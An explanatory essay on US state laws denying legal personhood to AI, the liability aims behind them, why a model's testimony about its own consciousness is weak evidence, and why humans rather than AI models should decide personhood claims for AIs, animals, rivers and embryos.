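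Whether an AI may be a legal person is a separate question from whether it may decide who is one. Companies are legal persons but cannot sit as judges, while the program that decides a British benefit claim can bind the claimant without being a legal person. A country could therefore deny AI systems every right and still let one decide whether an elephant is a legal person.

American states have so far legislated only on whether an AI can be a legal person. Alexander and Caviola (2026) count bills in 12 states since 2022. Four of these bills have become law. The table lists those four and the two unfinished bills that have attracted the most attention.

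| State | Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 | Bars any grant of personhood to AI | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 | Excludes AI from the general definition of "person" | Passed in 2023 |
| Utah | House Bill 249 | Bars courts, legislators and others from granting or recognising AI personhood | In force since May 2024 |
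| Tennessee | Public Chapter 781 | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person" in the state's code | Passed in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House Bill 3546 | Would declare that AI is not a person | Passed the House in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 | Would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from personhood | In committee, with no recorded vote |

Idaho passed the first of these laws, which had little to do with AI. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) describes how the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The governor signed the bill on 31 March 2022 (LegiScan, *ID H0720*, 2022), eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies and towns that were already legal persons keep that status under the law (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2023).

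Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) prohibits granting legal personhood to AI, as well as to bodies of water, weather, plants and astronomical objects. Utah passed the law while environmental groups were suing the state over the shrinking Great Salt Lake, as KPCW's *Lawmakers looking to close the door on legal personhood* (2024) reported. Under the definitions in Utah Code (2026), the ban binds courts and the legislature itself, though a later legislature could repeal it.

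North Dakota's law is weaker than its first draft, which would have barred personhood for AI, animals and even corporations, with an exception for existing ones. As passed, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* only defines the word "person". Alexander and Caviola describe all four state laws as bans, but Liebman points out that North Dakota's does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. FastDemocracy (2025) summarises Tennessee's law as a definition too. Under either law, a court must exclude AI when it reads a statute about "persons", but it would have more discretion than a Utah court if someone based a claim on another source of law.

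Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that after the Senate failed to pass it, the sponsor, Cody Maynard, said he would look at ways to revive some of his ideas. An Ohio House committee held three hearings on House Bill 469, the last on 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025). A technology industry group opposed the bill at that hearing. A Kentucky legislator has asked for a similar bill for 2027, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

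### Keeping companies liable

The sponsors' most practical aim is to stop companies from blaming their software. Maynard told SAN that companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents "onto the AI" (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). The Ohio bill would in effect outlaw the defence that "the AI did it", according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Ohio General Assembly's text of the bill makes the owner or user responsible for harm, and the developer liable for defects. A company couldn't avoid liability by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

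It is reasonable to worry that legal personhood for AI could shield developers from liability. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, explains that people who own or run a company are usually shielded from its debts. If a self-driving car were a person in the same way, a pedestrian it injured might be able to sue only the car, which would have no money of its own. The developer could give the car a fund or insurance, but might not provide enough.

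Alexander and Caviola think legal personhood could also help people harmed by AI agents. If an AI agent acted on its own and no human was clearly at fault, the injured person might have nobody to sue. An agent that owned property could pay damages, and might obey the law to avoid losing the money or computing power it needed for its goals. They accept that nobody yet knows whether legal penalties would influence such an agent, and they do not think today's language models should be legal persons.

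A state can protect the pedestrian without settling any of this. Kalantry notes that California now prohibits defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. Ohio could likewise pass its rules on owners' and developers' liability, and even its ban on AIs serving as company directors, without declaring that AI will never be conscious.

### A model as a witness about itself

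A model's own answer would be weak evidence for a court deciding whether the model was conscious. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their pain, hopes and fears, so a model would learn to produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Its developer then trains it to answer questions about itself in a particular way, which may be to deny having feelings or to call the question open, depending on the company.

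The value of the testimony depends on how much more often a conscious model would give it than an unconscious one. Suppose a court starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is conscious. It assumes that a conscious model would claim to be conscious 95% of the time, and that an unconscious one trained on the same text would do so 90% of the time. If the model makes the claim, the probability becomes

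(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105.

The testimony has raised it from 10% to 10.5%. A denial would be just as uninformative if the developer had trained the model to deny it.

Researchers can get better evidence by examining a model's internal workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time. Its reports about itself are therefore sometimes connected to its internal activity, but they are unreliable, and noticing a planted concept is not the same as feeling something.

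Courts let claimants testify in their own support, but judges look for other evidence before relying on that testimony. A court could treat a model's statement about its own legal personhood the same way. It could also let the model write the strongest argument for its claim, because the rule against judging one's own case doesn't apply to advocates. But if the model also gave the ruling, the training that makes its testimony weak evidence would shape the judgment too.

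### Humans also have a stake

The rule against judging one's own cause creates a problem for human judges as well. If AI systems became legal persons, people might have to compete with them for property, pay them for work or stop switching them off, so an AI with a good claim to personhood could fairly object that its opponents were judging it. Some legislators have been open about protecting human interests. Nichols, quoted by Kalantry, said that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences", and North Dakota's first draft would have made an individual's rights "superior and not equal to" those of AI.

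Human bias is a serious concern in deciding AI personhood, because people have often denied rights to others and profited from it. But replacing human judges with an AI would not ensure impartiality. A model ruling on another model's claim would belong to the same class as the claimant, and a ruling for one could benefit both. Its developer would also have a stake, though the direction is hard to predict. The company might lose a valuable product if the product became a person, or it might be glad to pass on its liability.

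When every possible judge has a stake in a case, courts allow judges to decide it despite that stake. In *United States v Will* (1980), federal judges had sued over their own pay, and the result would affect any judge who heard the case. The Supreme Court decided it because otherwise nobody could, and ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute. By the same reasoning, humans may have to rule on AI claims because no neutral third party exists. Their stake is also less direct than that of the mayor in *Tumey v Ohio* (1927), who received $12 for convicting the defendant. Judges routinely decide tax cases although they pay tax, since they share that interest with everybody else.

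In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada held that women were not "qualified persons" who could sit in the Senate. Five women appealed to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, and in 1929 its judges, all men, reversed the ruling. The women had been able to argue their case in public and appeal to a higher court further from Canadian politics, which suggests that such procedures can make judges with a stake in the outcome fairer. An AI claimant could appeal only to human judges, but a court could hear from outside scientists, appoint a human lawyer to argue for the AI and reconsider if the evidence changed.

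Those safeguards would address much of the concern about human bias without letting a model make the ruling. They would also need to protect people, because if AI systems could vote, whoever could make the most copies would have an advantage. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that even if today's kind of AI were conscious, it would not have the right sort of consciousness for personhood, partly because such systems resemble swarms more than individuals. If they are right about this resemblance, a court would struggle even to identify the claimant.

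### Laws with no expiry date

Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, argues in The Regulatory Review that the state laws are too final. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25–30% that AI will have some kind of inner experience within ten years. None of the laws or bills he examined expires, provides for a scientific review, or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. Alexander and Caviola agree that the laws are premature. They would ban particular dangers, such as AI voting or marriage to an AI, and study the rest.

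A legislature can repeal a ban on AI legal personhood by an ordinary vote, so these laws are less permanent than their critics suggest. Their main effect is to limit the courts. Without a ban, a judge with an unusual case and good evidence could recognise a narrow right, and a higher court could correct any mistake. Utah judges can no longer do this, so a claimant there has to persuade a legislature that AIs can't vote for. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases for animals, has challenged the Utah law, arguing that it intrudes on the courts' role. Rost describes the case as still pending.

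He proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment automatically trigger a review. Until then, either approach would keep the protection against companies shifting blame. With an expiry date, companies would also know exactly when to lobby, so legislators might prefer a review that leaves the ban in place until they vote to change it.

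Britain offers a model for the scientific part. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee to advise on how government policy affects animals that can feel. The Act lists the animals it covers, including octopuses and crabs, which the government added after an expert review found strong evidence that they are sentient. Ministers can add more invertebrates as evidence improves. Ministers respond to the committee's advice in Parliament, so humans still make the decision and can revise it.

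### Elephants, rivers and embryos

An AI model has no obvious stake in whether an elephant is a legal person. In *Nonhuman Rights Project v Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court refused by five votes to two to treat Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, as a person who could challenge her confinement. Both sides had evidence about elephants' intelligence, but the judges disagreed mainly about whether intelligence, or belonging to the human species, should count. Studies of elephant behaviour do not answer that question, so a model could not settle it by summarising them all.

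Whether a river should be a legal person is more a question of usefulness than of inner life. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 as part of a settlement with Māori, and two people act on its behalf. Alexander, Simon and Pinard argue that in such cases the legal person is really an organisation of humans with duties towards the river. An AI model could help the river's two representatives monitor pollution, but they have to decide how to weigh a farmer's need for water against the river's health.

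The Alabama Supreme Court held in *LePage v Center for Reproductive Medicine* (2024) that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several fertility clinics paused treatment, and the legislature soon protected them from liability. Kalantry finds that legislators in Idaho and Utah use human genetics as the test for personhood, so both states treat embryos as persons and refuse to treat AI as one, although they recognise companies as persons. A model could usefully flag that inconsistency to a legislator. A draft in the Tennessee General Assembly dealt with both subjects, defining "human being" to include embryos and "natural person" to exclude AI.

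Kalantry prefers a test by the legal scholar Jessica Berg, which considers the interests of the entity, of other people and of society. Under this test, Kalantry would deny personhood to both embryos and current AI. Someone who believes that human life has full value from conception would reject the test, and no measurement of an embryo would change their mind. A model could apply either view consistently, but someone has to choose which one it applies. If a court used a model to rule on embryos, it might adopt the developer's answer without any legislator having voted for it.
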